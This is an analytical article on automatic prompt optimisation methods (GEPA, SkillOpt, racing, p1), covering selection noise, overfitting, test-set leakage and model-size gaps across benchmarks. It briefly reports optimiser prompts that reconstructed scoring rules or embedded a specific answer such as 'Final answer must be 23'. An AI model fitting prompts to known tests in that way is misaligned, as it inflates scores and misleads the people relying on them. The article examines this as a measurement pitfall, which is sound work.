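Even the best model should score well below 100% on the task set, but not because some tasks are impossible. A talk by Martin in October 2026, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026), described sets that seem to have 20 points left to gain, where the missing points all come from vague tasks that no model can solve. Running a search on such a set uses a lot of tokens and achieves nothing. A task that fails on every run may be one of these. In a good task, two experts would reach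 the same verdict and the instructions mention everything the grader checks. A developer who only wants to improve a small model needs a set on which that model can still gain points, but measuring the like-for-like gap requires a set on which the large model can gain points too.

Lastly, scores should vary little between runs. Variation can be large for agents, which depend on servers and software as well as on the model. Cline's *open sourcing evals for open weight agents* reports that the same coding agent, with the same model, scored 38.2%, 44.9% and 48.3% in three runs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The number of errors fell from 20 to 17 to 9, so failed calls may explain much of the difference. With another model, the three scores were within 3.3 points of each other, but 24% of the tasks changed result. Anthropic found that giving the test machines five times as much memory raised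 scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by 1.54 points. If an optimiser tests two prompts under different conditions, it may mistake the effect of those conditions for a difference between the prompts.

Martin advises against collecting only examples that the current model gets wrong, because such a set measures one model's weaknesses, which the next model may not share. A better rule is to include a hard example only if a person can explain why it is hard. Real user traffic is biased towards easy examples, since people tend to ask for things they expect to work. Husain agrees with most of these principles but found that users of the software had to choose a failure to test before anyone had read the conversations. Reading them first would have shown which failures were common enough to matter.

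### The quick test and the full validation run

A full validation run can take 300 rollouts per candidate, so GEPA first compares each candidate with its parent on three training examples, which takes only six rollouts.

Three examples can't measure a prompt accurately. Suppose a candidate corrects its parent's errors on 20% of all messages and introduces new errors on 5%, a net improvement of 15 percentage points. On three messages chosen at random, it has only a 44% chance of scoring higher than its parent. A candidate that fixes 10% and breaks 10%, for no net improvement, has a 22% chance. Real candidates pass more often than this, because the optimiser model has just read the errors on those same three examples. The quick test still works because it only has to make better candidates more likely to pass than worse ones. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate wastes six rollouts, and the optimiser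 model can propose something similar later.

A run by Giummarra and colleagues illustrates both stages. GEPA optimised a one-line prompt for MATH-500, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model and Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser model. The seed prompt had a composite score of 0.859 on the 100 validation examples. The first rewrite scored 0.8675, and a rewrite of that scored 0.9185. GEPA discarded the next two proposals because they failed the quick test, which used five examples in this run. A final candidate passed and scored 0.912. The four full validation runs used 400 of the 445 rollouts.

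GEPA generally uses most of its rollout budget on validation. Agrawal and colleagues gave it 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark with Qwen3 8B, but it needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. Most of the rest were used to choose between candidates.

### Greedy, beam and Pareto selection

The program must also choose which prompt to revise next. Greedy selection always takes the one with the highest average score. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best prompts and revises those. Pareto selection keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant.

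The invented table below shows scores for three prompts on the customer messages from the first section. A score of 1 means the task model gave the right label.

| Message and correct label | A: "If the customer wants to cancel, answer cancellation, whatever the reason" | B: "Answer cancellation if the message contains the word cancel" | C: "Answer billing if the message mentions money" |
|---|---|---|---|
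| "You charged me twice, please close my account" (cancellation) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cancel my subscription, your prices are too high" (cancellation) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The payment page keeps crashing" (technical) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Please cancel the second payment" (billing) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Greedy selection revises A every time. A beam of two keeps A and B, so it drops the only prompt that gets the last message right. Pareto selection goes through these steps:

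1. It finds the best score on each message, which is 1 in every row.
2. It lists the prompts that reach that score on at least one message. All three do.
3. It removes any prompt that another prompt dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every message and better on at least one. A dominates B, so B goes. Nothing dominates C.
4. It counts the messages on which each remaining prompt has the best score. A has three and C has one.
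5. It picks the next parent at random in proportion to those counts, so it revises A three times in four and C one time in four.

C is a poor prompt, but it contains the idea that a request can be about money even when the customer writes "cancel". A revision of C might add a rule that closing an account counts as cancellation, and end up better than anything derived from A. However, a bad prompt can stay in the pool through luck on a single example, so Pareto selection uses some rollouts on prompts that lead to no improvement. Weighting by the number of examples limits this waste.

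Agrawal and colleagues compared the three rules on four benchmarks, with Qwen3 8B as the task model and the rest of GEPA unchanged.

| Rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | +6.05 |
| Beam of four | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | +5.11 |
| Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | +12.44 |

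Pareto selection gave the best score on every benchmark and about twice the average gain of the other methods. In Agrawal and colleagues' example of greedy search, the optimiser found one improvement straight away, then used its remaining rollouts without improving it further. Keeping four prompts instead of one did not help, probably because the prompts with the best average scores tend to be closely related. The comparison isolates the selection rule well, but it covers one small model and one optimiser, and GEPA's inventors ran it.

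GEPA uses Pareto selection only to decide which prompt to revise. It then returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set, as greedy and beam search do. On IFBench, greedy search returned a prompt that scored 6.46 points below the seed prompts on the test set, even though it must have scored at least as well as them on validation, because the seed was in the pool.

### Racing

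Racing, a technique from automated machine learning, also saves rollouts by dropping a candidate as soon as it is clearly losing. All the candidates run on a first block of examples, and a statistical test removes those significantly worse than the leaders. The rest run on the next block, and so on until few candidates or no examples remain.

Suppose ten candidates compete on 100 examples in blocks of 20. Testing every candidate on every example takes 1,000 rollouts. If racing leaves six candidates after the first block, four after the second and three after that, the total is 200 + 120 + 80 + 60 + 60 = 520. Most of the saving comes from dropping the weakest prompts early, and racing still tests the last three on all 100 examples.

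*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) adds racing to an evolutionary optimiser that also penalises long prompts. It beat earlier optimisers in 11 of 15 cases, by up to 21% in accuracy, and did better even with small budgets. Racing accounts for only part of that lead, because CAPO chooses worked examples as well as instructions.

Racing and Pareto selection conflict to some extent. Racing would probably eliminate candidate C in the table above after one block, while GEPA's Pareto selection keeps it because it is good at something unusual.

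### How much of a gain is luck

Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate prompts makes the chosen prompt look better than it is. This is the selection noise described in the first section, and its size can be estimated.

A candidate's measured gain is the average, over $n$ validation examples, of its score minus the seed prompt's score. If these differences have standard deviation $\sigma$, the measured gain has a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. When the optimiser tests $k$ candidates that are really no better or worse than the seed, each measured gain is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ times $Z_j$, a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The optimiser keeps the candidate with the largest gain, so its expected measured gain is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ times the expected value of $M = \max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)$.

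For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_j}\big] \;=\; k\,e^{t^2/2}$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln k}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2\ln k}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The expected gain from luck alone is therefore at most about

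$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Giummarra and colleagues use this formula as a rough guide. In one of their GEPA runs, $n = 100$, $k = 9$ and $\sigma = 0.181$. The random error is $0.181/10 = 0.0181$ and $\sqrt{2\ln 9} \approx 2.10$, so the estimate is 0.038, or 3.8 points. This is slightly high for so few candidates, because the largest of nine independent standard normal draws averages about 1.49, which would give 2.7 points. They also simulated the effect 20,000 times by randomly flipping the signs of the measured differences and keeping the best of nine. The median gain was 2.6 points, and 5% of the simulations gave more than 4.6.

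An optimiser's candidates are usually similar, which further reduces the effect of luck, because nine similar prompts give fewer chances of a lucky score than nine independent ones.

### Validation gains that disappeared

Giummarra and colleagues then checked whether the validation gains held on fresh examples. Besides GEPA, they tested SkillOpt, which gradually edits a skill, a document of instructions placed before the model's input. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a validation set, called the selection set. The table gives the results of their four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points. The GEPA rows use the composite score, while the SkillOpt rows use F1 for HotpotQA and exact match for MATH-500.

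| Run | $n$ | $k$ | Luck, by the formula | Luck, 95th percentile of simulations | Validation gain | Test change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

Only one gain was larger than luck could easily produce, and it was the only one that mostly held up. A 6-point validation gain was good evidence of improvement in one MATH-500 run but weak evidence in the other, which had half as many examples and nearly seven times as many attempts.

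A harmful edit can also pass selection by luck. The only edit SkillOpt accepted for HotpotQA added an instruction to include qualifiers, so the model wrote answers like "8,211 at the 2010 census". This helped on a few selection examples whose expected answers contained a qualifier, but on the test set the answers became longer and the average score fell. In the MATH-500 run, the skill contained facts from particular training problems, including one about a regular octahedron, which were little use on new problems.

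The formula does not explain every result. With Qwen3.8-27B as the task model, SkillOpt raised F1 on the HotpotQA selection set from 0.620 to 0.776, far more than chance should allow, yet test F1 fell by 3.22 points. The starting score is odd because the plain prompt scored 0.822 on the test set, and a 20-point gap is too wide for chance. Perhaps a problem affected only the selection run and the edit fixed it. This run supports Giummarra and colleagues' view that the formula should not serve as a pass mark.

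GEPA returned the seed prompt for Qwen on HotpotQA because no other candidate beat it. An optimiser that keeps the seed as a candidate can return it unchanged.

### Answers gained and lost

An average can also hide how many answers a new prompt changes. Mitra and Mahmud counted the test examples that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. Their optimiser used GPT-5 to write prompts for two small OpenAI models over at most three rounds. The benchmarks included questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in a US court, and six subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

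| Benchmark and task model | Validation change (points) | Test change (points) | Answers gained | Answers lost | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
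| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 393 |

The split between gains and losses is a simple test of whether a prompt helped. If a new prompt made no real difference, each changed answer would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would then happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the IFBench improvement is probably real. A split of 7 to 6 could easily be chance.

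These counts also show why some validation scores are noisy. When answers are either right or wrong, $\sigma^2$ equals the share of answers that changed minus the square of the average gain. For hearsay with GPT-4.1 mini, 13 of 49 test answers changed, so $\sigma$ is about 0.51. With three candidates and only 25 validation examples, the formula gives about 15 points from luck alone, which would account for most of the 20-point validation gain.

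Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples. The optimiser model had also read the validation examples, which probably widened the gap. In two runs, the returned prompt got one fewer validation example right than the seed prompt but did better than the seed on the test set.

A model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud re-ran an unchanged IFBench prompt with GPT-4o mini, one of 42 answers changed, compared with ten in their main run, which used an edited prompt. So most of the changes on that benchmark came from editing the prompt.

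A company replacing a prompt already in use may care more about answers that become wrong than about average accuracy, because customers notice when something stops working. Mitra and Mahmud tried telling the optimiser model which answers its last edit had fixed and broken. Over five runs on the hearsay questions, this cut the number of changed answers on the training examples from 5.2 per round to 3.1. Test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

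### Letting test examples into the search

In a separate experiment on the hearsay questions, Mitra and Mahmud measured how much a score can rise if the optimiser model sees the test examples. They used 30 training examples, 64 test examples and two rounds of revision. When they kept the test examples out of the search, optimisation raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47. When they supplied those examples as feedback, the number rose to 61.

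The second score, 95.3%, shows how well a prompt can be fitted to 64 known cases, but not how well it would do on a new one. In practice, test data usually leaks in less obvious ways. A developer may turn the test set into another validation set by running several finished prompts on it and publishing the best, or by reading the test errors and adjusting the seed prompt before trying again.

To check whether their 19 final prompts contained copied examples, Mitra and Mahmud searched them for any run of eight words that also appeared in the benchmarks. Sixteen had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template. A search like this detects only copied wording, so it would miss a prompt that describes a test case in different words.

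### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is a larger validation set, but random error falls only with the square root of $n$. In the run where luck accounted for about 3.8 points, reducing that to 1 point would take roughly 1,440 validation examples instead of 100. Trying three candidates instead of nine would reduce the effect of luck by only 30%. Agrawal and colleagues instead suggest smaller or changing validation sets, because validation uses most of the rollouts. This reduces the number of rollouts but makes a candidate more likely to win by luck. A compromise is to search with a modest validation set, then test the best two or three candidates and the seed on a larger batch of fresh examples.

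Running the same prompt several times averages out randomness in the model's answers and in the servers, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of examples. Repeating the whole optimisation shows whether the optimiser reliably finds something useful. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated their optimisation with Qwen3.8-27B, three of the four runs produced a different prompt or skill. SkillOpt's document for HotpotQA scored 0.818 on the test set the first time and 0.789 the second.

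Developers should also hide some examples from the optimiser model. The tool in Martin's talk shows the model only failures from the training set, then scores each new version on both that set and a second one. According to Huxiu's summary, a training score that climbs while the other stays flat is an early sign of overfitting, or learning the quirks of particular examples. One search added a text-recognition tool because a single test question needed it, although the real application never did. If the developer uses the second set to decide which version to keep, it becomes a validation set, and the final measurement needs a third set.

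The developer should run that final test once, using the same examples for the seed prompt and the winner, so that the answers gained and lost can be counted. The test also needs enough examples to distinguish a real gain from random error. If a new prompt changes 15% of the answers and improves accuracy by 5 points, that takes about 240 examples. The company with twenty test messages could detect only a very large improvement.

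## What a better prompt changes in a model whose weights are fixed

A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, only how the model uses them on a particular input. Sometimes that is enough for a small model to do what a larger one does, but it depends on why the small model was making mistakes, and there are some that no wording can fix.

### Why words can stand in for scale

Training gives a model many abilities that a bare question does not bring out. The small models in the first section could classify film reviews as positive or negative, but without an instruction some of them continued the review instead. Clear instructions give a small model the information about the user's intent that a larger model may infer without them.

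A prompt can also supply facts that no model has, whatever its size. Only the company's staff know its rule that "You charged me twice, please close my account" counts as a cancellation, so a larger model would also need the rule in its prompt.

Finally, a prompt can make a model do more computation. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so working through a problem for 300 tokens before answering takes far more arithmetic than answering at once. It also lets the model read its own intermediate results. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that, on HotpotQA, three optimisers produced prompts that led the task model to reason visibly before answering, and these prompts scored higher than the initial one. With the initial prompt, 90% of outputs were no longer than 85 tokens. With the optimised prompts, the equivalent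 limit was between 235 and 355 tokens. The experimenters didn't test the effect of reasoning separately, so it is only the likely cause of the gain.

### Where words cannot

All of this depends on abilities that the weights already contain. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states informally that a new task must not differ too much from the pretraining data, because otherwise the weights lack the mechanisms to solve it.

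*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict tosses from coins of every possible bias. After a long run of heads, it correctly predicts heads with near certainty. In a new task where every coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, the right prediction after such a run is 80%. A prompt can only add imaginary tosses to the start of the sequence. If it adds a few, a long run of heads still pushes the network's prediction towards certainty. If it adds thousands, the prediction hardly moves, whichever coin is being tossed. Unlike training, a prompt can't change how the network updates its predictions. This limit held even for soft prompts, which replace words with trained lists of numbers and are more flexible than text.

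A prompt's length also limits how much it can specify. A thousand customer messages can be sorted into three categories in about $10^{477}$ ways, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are only about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Whatever the model, most of these sortings therefore have no 100-token prompt that produces them. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Real tasks are rarely arbitrary, and one sentence about cancellations can settle how to sort thousands of messages. But if a task depends on thousands of unrelated facts, either the prompt or the weights must contain them.

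### Headroom

An optimiser's true gain cannot exceed the headroom, which is the best score any prompt could reach minus the starting score. Giummarra and colleagues add that headroom depends on the combination of model, task, scoring rule and server, not just the model.

Nobody can measure headroom directly, because that would require trying every possible prompt. Finding a better prompt shows only that the headroom is at least as large as the improvement. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their proof uses specially constructed models, so it does not show that good prompts are hard to find for ordinary models.

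The distance to a perfect score is a poor predictor of how much a prompt edit will help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* compared the two and found a rank correlation of only 0.047, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. Some of the missing points come from questions the model cannot answer with any prompt.

Failure to find a better prompt is also weak evidence that none exists, because a different optimiser may succeed. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested several optimisers on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On a financial analysis task, the optimiser ESPO found no improvement for GPT-6, while GEPA raised the score from 0.704 to 0.891. (The paper's text gives the gain as 0.14, which does not match those scores.) The test had only 20 examples, and part of the gain came from a prompt that had reconstructed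 the scoring rules. Even so, the ESPO result alone would have suggested that the prompt could not be improved.

There is stronger evidence that a better prompt would help little when the starting score is high, careful handwritten prompts do no better, and validation gains disappear on new examples.

### Three sources of gain

A higher score can mean that the model reasons better, that it presents its answers in a form the scorer accepts, or that more of its requests finish. Giummarra and colleagues separate these effects because they differ in practical value. In the customer-message example, the rule about cancellations improves the substance of the answers, and "Reply with the label only" improves their form. A prompt that keeps the model from thinking so long that the request times out would let more requests finish.

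A better output format can be useful, since a program that expects one word can't use a sentence. But it is weak evidence that the small model can now solve problems that only a larger one could solve before.

Yang and Li also conclude that prompts can fix errors of format but not missing knowledge or output that is cut off. Their evidence that prompts can't make up for missing knowledge is fairly good. On 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, every method scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA accepted no new prompt in 28 attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, GEPA added rules on topics like how to write chemical structures, but its score did not improve.

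Their conclusion about cut-off output is too strong. They limited answers to 150 tokens, and no prompt raised the score above about 0.15. With a looser limit, a prompt can help by shortening the answer, as it did in the study by Giummarra and colleagues.

### The two-model study

That study tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights but uses 13 billion at a time, and Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion, both on laptop-class Apple hardware. Each model answered the same 250 MATH-500 problems and 500 HotpotQA questions with four prompts: a one-line instruction, the prompt GEPA evolved from it, that instruction plus a SkillOpt skill, and a prompt written by hand. The table gives exact match for MATH-500 and F1 for HotpotQA.

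| Test and model | One line | GEPA | SkillOpt | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 were too large to be chance. The handwritten prompt asked for concise step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. It gained 4 points on Qwen and 2 on DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gain could be chance.

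On HotpotQA, no prompt beat "Reply with the short answer only". The handwritten prompt scored about 2 points lower on both models, although its advice to combine paragraphs and give an exact short answer sounds sensible. In an earlier trial, GEPA started from a handwritten prompt, ran for almost ten hours and returned the same prompt. These results are the signs of little headroom described above.

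GEPA's largest gains in the previous sections were on HotpotQA, but those systems had to search for documents, and their seed prompts did not explain that a search had already taken place. Here each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the answer, so the model needed much less explanation.

DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 came almost entirely from the form of the answers. GEPA's prompt told the model to work the problem out internally and output only the final answer in a box. It also asked for exact values instead of decimals, and for multiple-choice letters in the format the scorer expected. Giummarra and colleagues checked every test problem whose result changed:

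| Change from the one-line prompt to GEPA's | Problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong to right: the model had used all 4,096 tokens without giving a boxed answer | 12 |
| Wrong to right: the answer was correct but in a form the scorer rejected | 6 |
| Right to wrong: the answer was missing or cut off | 3 |
| Right to wrong: the answer was a different, incorrect value | 1 |

They found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected faulty mathematics, although they could not read the unfinished reasoning in the first 12. The average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, and the average response time from 66 seconds to 46.

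The cause of Qwen's gain is less clear. GEPA's prompt corrected 22 answers and introduced 3 errors. One request failed with each prompt, so failed requests don't explain the difference. Scores on the 139 hardest problems rose from 0.741 to 0.871, while those on the 65 easiest did not change. This pattern may reflect better reasoning, but it may also come from the prompt's instruction to finish quickly, since a model is most likely to run out of tokens on hard problems. The published item-by-item check covers only DeepSeek, so it is unknown how much of Qwen's gain came from better mathematics.

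The longer prompt also raised total token use by 63%. Qwen wrote fewer tokens per answer but read about 1,414 instead of 163.

Completion mattered most in an earlier run of the Qwen experiment, when the server was less reliable. With the one-line prompt, 40 of the 250 MATH-500 requests failed, compared with 26 with GEPA's prompt. The score rose from 0.804 to 0.852, or 12 more correct answers. Since 14 more requests finished, completion could explain the whole gain. The prompts ran one after another, so part of the difference may be due to the state of the server rather than the wording.

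### Which edits help which tasks

The two-model study explains a few prompts in detail, while *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* looks for patterns in about 20,000 prompt edits. The main analysis uses 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy, and the other 17,708, from TextGrad and GEPA, serve as a rough check. GPT-4o rated each DSPy prompt on twelve features, such as clarity and irrelevant content. A simple program also searched the added text for stock phrases. The analysis compared edits that increased a feature with edits that did not, weighting the edits so that the two groups had similar starting prompts.

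Only four of 75 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What the edit added | Task | Associated difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| Requests to monitor its own reasoning | Joining the last letters of words | +6.2 |
| Reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | School arithmetic | −10.3 |
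| Requests to be brief or simple | True-or-false expressions and coin-flip puzzles | −8.3 |

The penalty for brevity makes sense if the task model needs to write out its steps. On MATH-500, by contrast, a prompt for shorter output raised DeepSeek's score. DeepSeek had a separate reasoning stage before its visible answer, so it could leave out the explanation and still work through the problem.

These results are associations, and some rest on limited evidence. The arithmetic result comes mainly from one data set, MultiArith, where 64 edits with reminders were associated with a 28-point difference. On GSM8K, only 14 such edits were associated with a 2-point difference. The models already scored about 97% on arithmetic, so an edit could lower the score far more than raise it. Optimisers may also add reminders when a prompt is already failing, which would make the reminders look worse than they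 are.

The best mix of content also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Google's small Flash Lite model gained the most, with prompts averaging only 930 characters. About 78% of the text was examples and the rest was chess advice. GEPA's winning prompts for other models were two to four times as long.

### Can a prompt add reasoning ability?

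A better prompt can help a model much more if the model hasn't already learned to reason at length before answering. The models in the DeepSeek audit and the GPQA tests had learned to do this, which may be why prompts seemed only to tidy up their answers. In a small check within the edit-level study, an older 7-billion-weight model answered 28% of 25 GSM8K questions correctly. When the prompt asked it to reason in steps and mark its final answer, it answered 60% correctly.

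In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on harder mathematics. The task model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights and no separate reasoning stage. They used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the model to write prompts for the first, whose weights stayed frozen. The training problems came from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The test problems came from later contests, including two from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

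| Prompt | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 |
| GEPA, 30 problems | 46.87 | 54.22 | 40.57 | 27.08 |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 problems | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 |
| p1, two selected problems | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 |

p1 gained about 7 points on AIME 2025 and 8 on AIME 2026 using two problems, while GEPA and ordinary reinforcement learning gained almost nothing using all 30.

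GEPA's prompt contained many facts about the training problems, including a worked solution to one, and ended with the statement "Final answer must be 23". The p1 prompt contained no mathematics. It told the model to think aloud in plain text and to include its doubts, dead ends and backtracking. This prompt also helped a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

This prompt probably made the model use abilities it already had. The gain was much smaller with Qwen3-1.7B, which has fewer weights and already reasoned at length because Gao and colleagues ran it in thinking mode. Its AIME 2025 score rose only from 35.63 to 36.98, and its score on the February HMMT fell slightly. A prompt can therefore improve a model's reasoning, in the sense that the model solves more new problems, but most of that gain may disappear once training has taught the model to think before it answers.

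### Why two problems worked better than thirty

An optimiser can only improve a prompt if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Suppose it tests $N$ prompts on $K$ problems and has the task model answer each problem $M$ times. Let $p_n^k$ be the chance that the model solves problem $k$ with prompt $n$, let $p_n$ be the average of those chances over the problems, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all the prompts. Gao and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measured scores has two parts:

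$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences between prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{p_n^k(1-p_n^k)}{KM}}_{\text{luck in the answers}}$$

The luck term depends mainly on the total number of answers, $KM$. If the model solves each problem about half the time, one answer to each of 30 problems gives a random error of about 9 points in a prompt's score. Sixteen answers to each of two problems give almost the same error.

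The real differences between prompts tend to shrink as the set of problems grows. Suppose one prompt solves a geometry problem 80% of the time and a counting problem 40% of the time, and another prompt does the reverse. They differ by 40 points on each problem but tie at an average of 60%. Contest problems vary so much that differences like these cancelled out, leaving every prompt with nearly the same average over the 30 problems, and the 9 points of random variation hid whatever difference remained.

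The p1 method therefore selects the problems that best separate prompts. It runs a set of candidate prompts many times on every problem, calculates the variance between prompts for each pair of problems, subtracts the part due to chance, and trains on a pair that scores highly. This selection takes a lot of computation. The analysis that led to the method used more than 60,000 runs to test 16 prompts 128 times on each of 30 problems.

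GEPA scored no better when it received the same two problems as its training or validation set, so selecting the problems does not by itself explain the gain. The number of problems also mattered. Training on one of the two alone gave 47.81 on AIME 2025, and a different single problem gave 44.95, below the original prompt's score. Another selected pair gave 50.10. Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's score is guaranteed to carry over to new questions only if the sample has roughly as many examples as the prompt has tokens. The p1 prompt is hundreds of tokens long, so it has no such guarantee, and the evidence that it generalises is its scores on the later contests.

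Optimising a prompt on only a few problems is the wrong approach when the same advice helps on almost every example. On IFBench, GEPA raised the same 4-billion-weight model from 35.03 to 39.12, and reinforcement learning on all 64 training examples raised it to 39.46. p1 reached 37.41 with 16 selected examples and 35.37 with one.

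## How much of the gap to larger models prompt optimisation closes

A company that already uses a large model with a plain prompt, and only wants the same results for less money, can compare that setup with a small model whose prompt has been optimised. Measuring the gap between the models on equal terms requires optimising both prompts. A small model can beat the large one in the first comparison but trail it by more in the second than it did when both prompts were plain.

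### Databricks' information-extraction test

In 2025 Databricks tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion weights, on IE Bench, a benchmark it built from financial, legal, commercial and healthcare documents. The model reads a document, sometimes more than 100 pages long, and fills in a structured record, sometimes with more than 70 fields. With plain prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest and gpt-oss-120b was the best open model.

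The published gains are enough to calculate both gaps. Let $s$ be gpt-oss-120b's score with its plain prompt and $l$ be Opus 4.1's score with its plain prompt.

1. Optimisation raised gpt-oss-120b by 4.3 points, to $s + 4.3$.
2. This was 2.2 points above plain Opus 4.1, so $s + 4.3 = l + 2.2$. The original gap, $l - s$, was therefore 2.1 points.
3. Optimisation raised Opus 4.1 by 6.4 points, to $l + 6.4$.
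4. The like-for-like gap is $(l + 6.4) - (s + 4.3) = 2.1 + 6.4 - 4.3 = 4.2$ points.

With an optimised prompt, gpt-oss-120b beat the larger model running on a plain prompt, at about a ninetieth of the serving cost. When both had optimised prompts, however, the larger model's lead was twice what it had been with plain prompts. Optimisation also raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper Anthropic model, by 4.8 points, which widened its lead over gpt-oss-120b by 0.5 points.

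The test favoured gpt-oss-120b, the small model, in one respect, because the stronger Sonnet 4 wrote its prompts, while Opus 4.1 wrote its own. When gpt-oss-120b wrote its own prompts, it gained 4.0 points, and the gap between it and Opus 4.1 would then be 4.5 points.

The 90-fold cost ratio reflects prices more than ability. Opus 4.1 cost 90 times as much to run as gpt-oss-120b but scored only 2.1 points higher before prompt optimisation. Sonnet 4 performed similarly to Opus 4.1 at about 20 times the cost of gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5 cost about 10 times as much. Databricks did not optimise prompts for GPT-5, so the test omits a model that might have offered high accuracy for much less than Opus 4.1.

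Databricks sells the optimisation software and hosts gpt-oss-120b for customers, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the first comparison, but it also published the gains for the Claude models. The post gives no margins of error, and a 2.1-point change in the gap could be partly noise.

### GEPA's six benchmarks, task by task

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini with the same six benchmarks, which allows a task-by-task comparison. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1 mini, but it was the stronger model overall. The last three columns give its lead in points, calculated from the published scores. A minus sign means that Qwen3 8B was ahead.

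| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, seed | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, seed | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA | Lead, neither optimised | Lead, only Qwen3 8B optimised | Lead, both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 69.00 | −4.33 | −24.33 | 6.67 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 52.72 | 10.89 | 9.18 | 14.11 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 51.67 | 11.00 | −6.00 | −0.66 |
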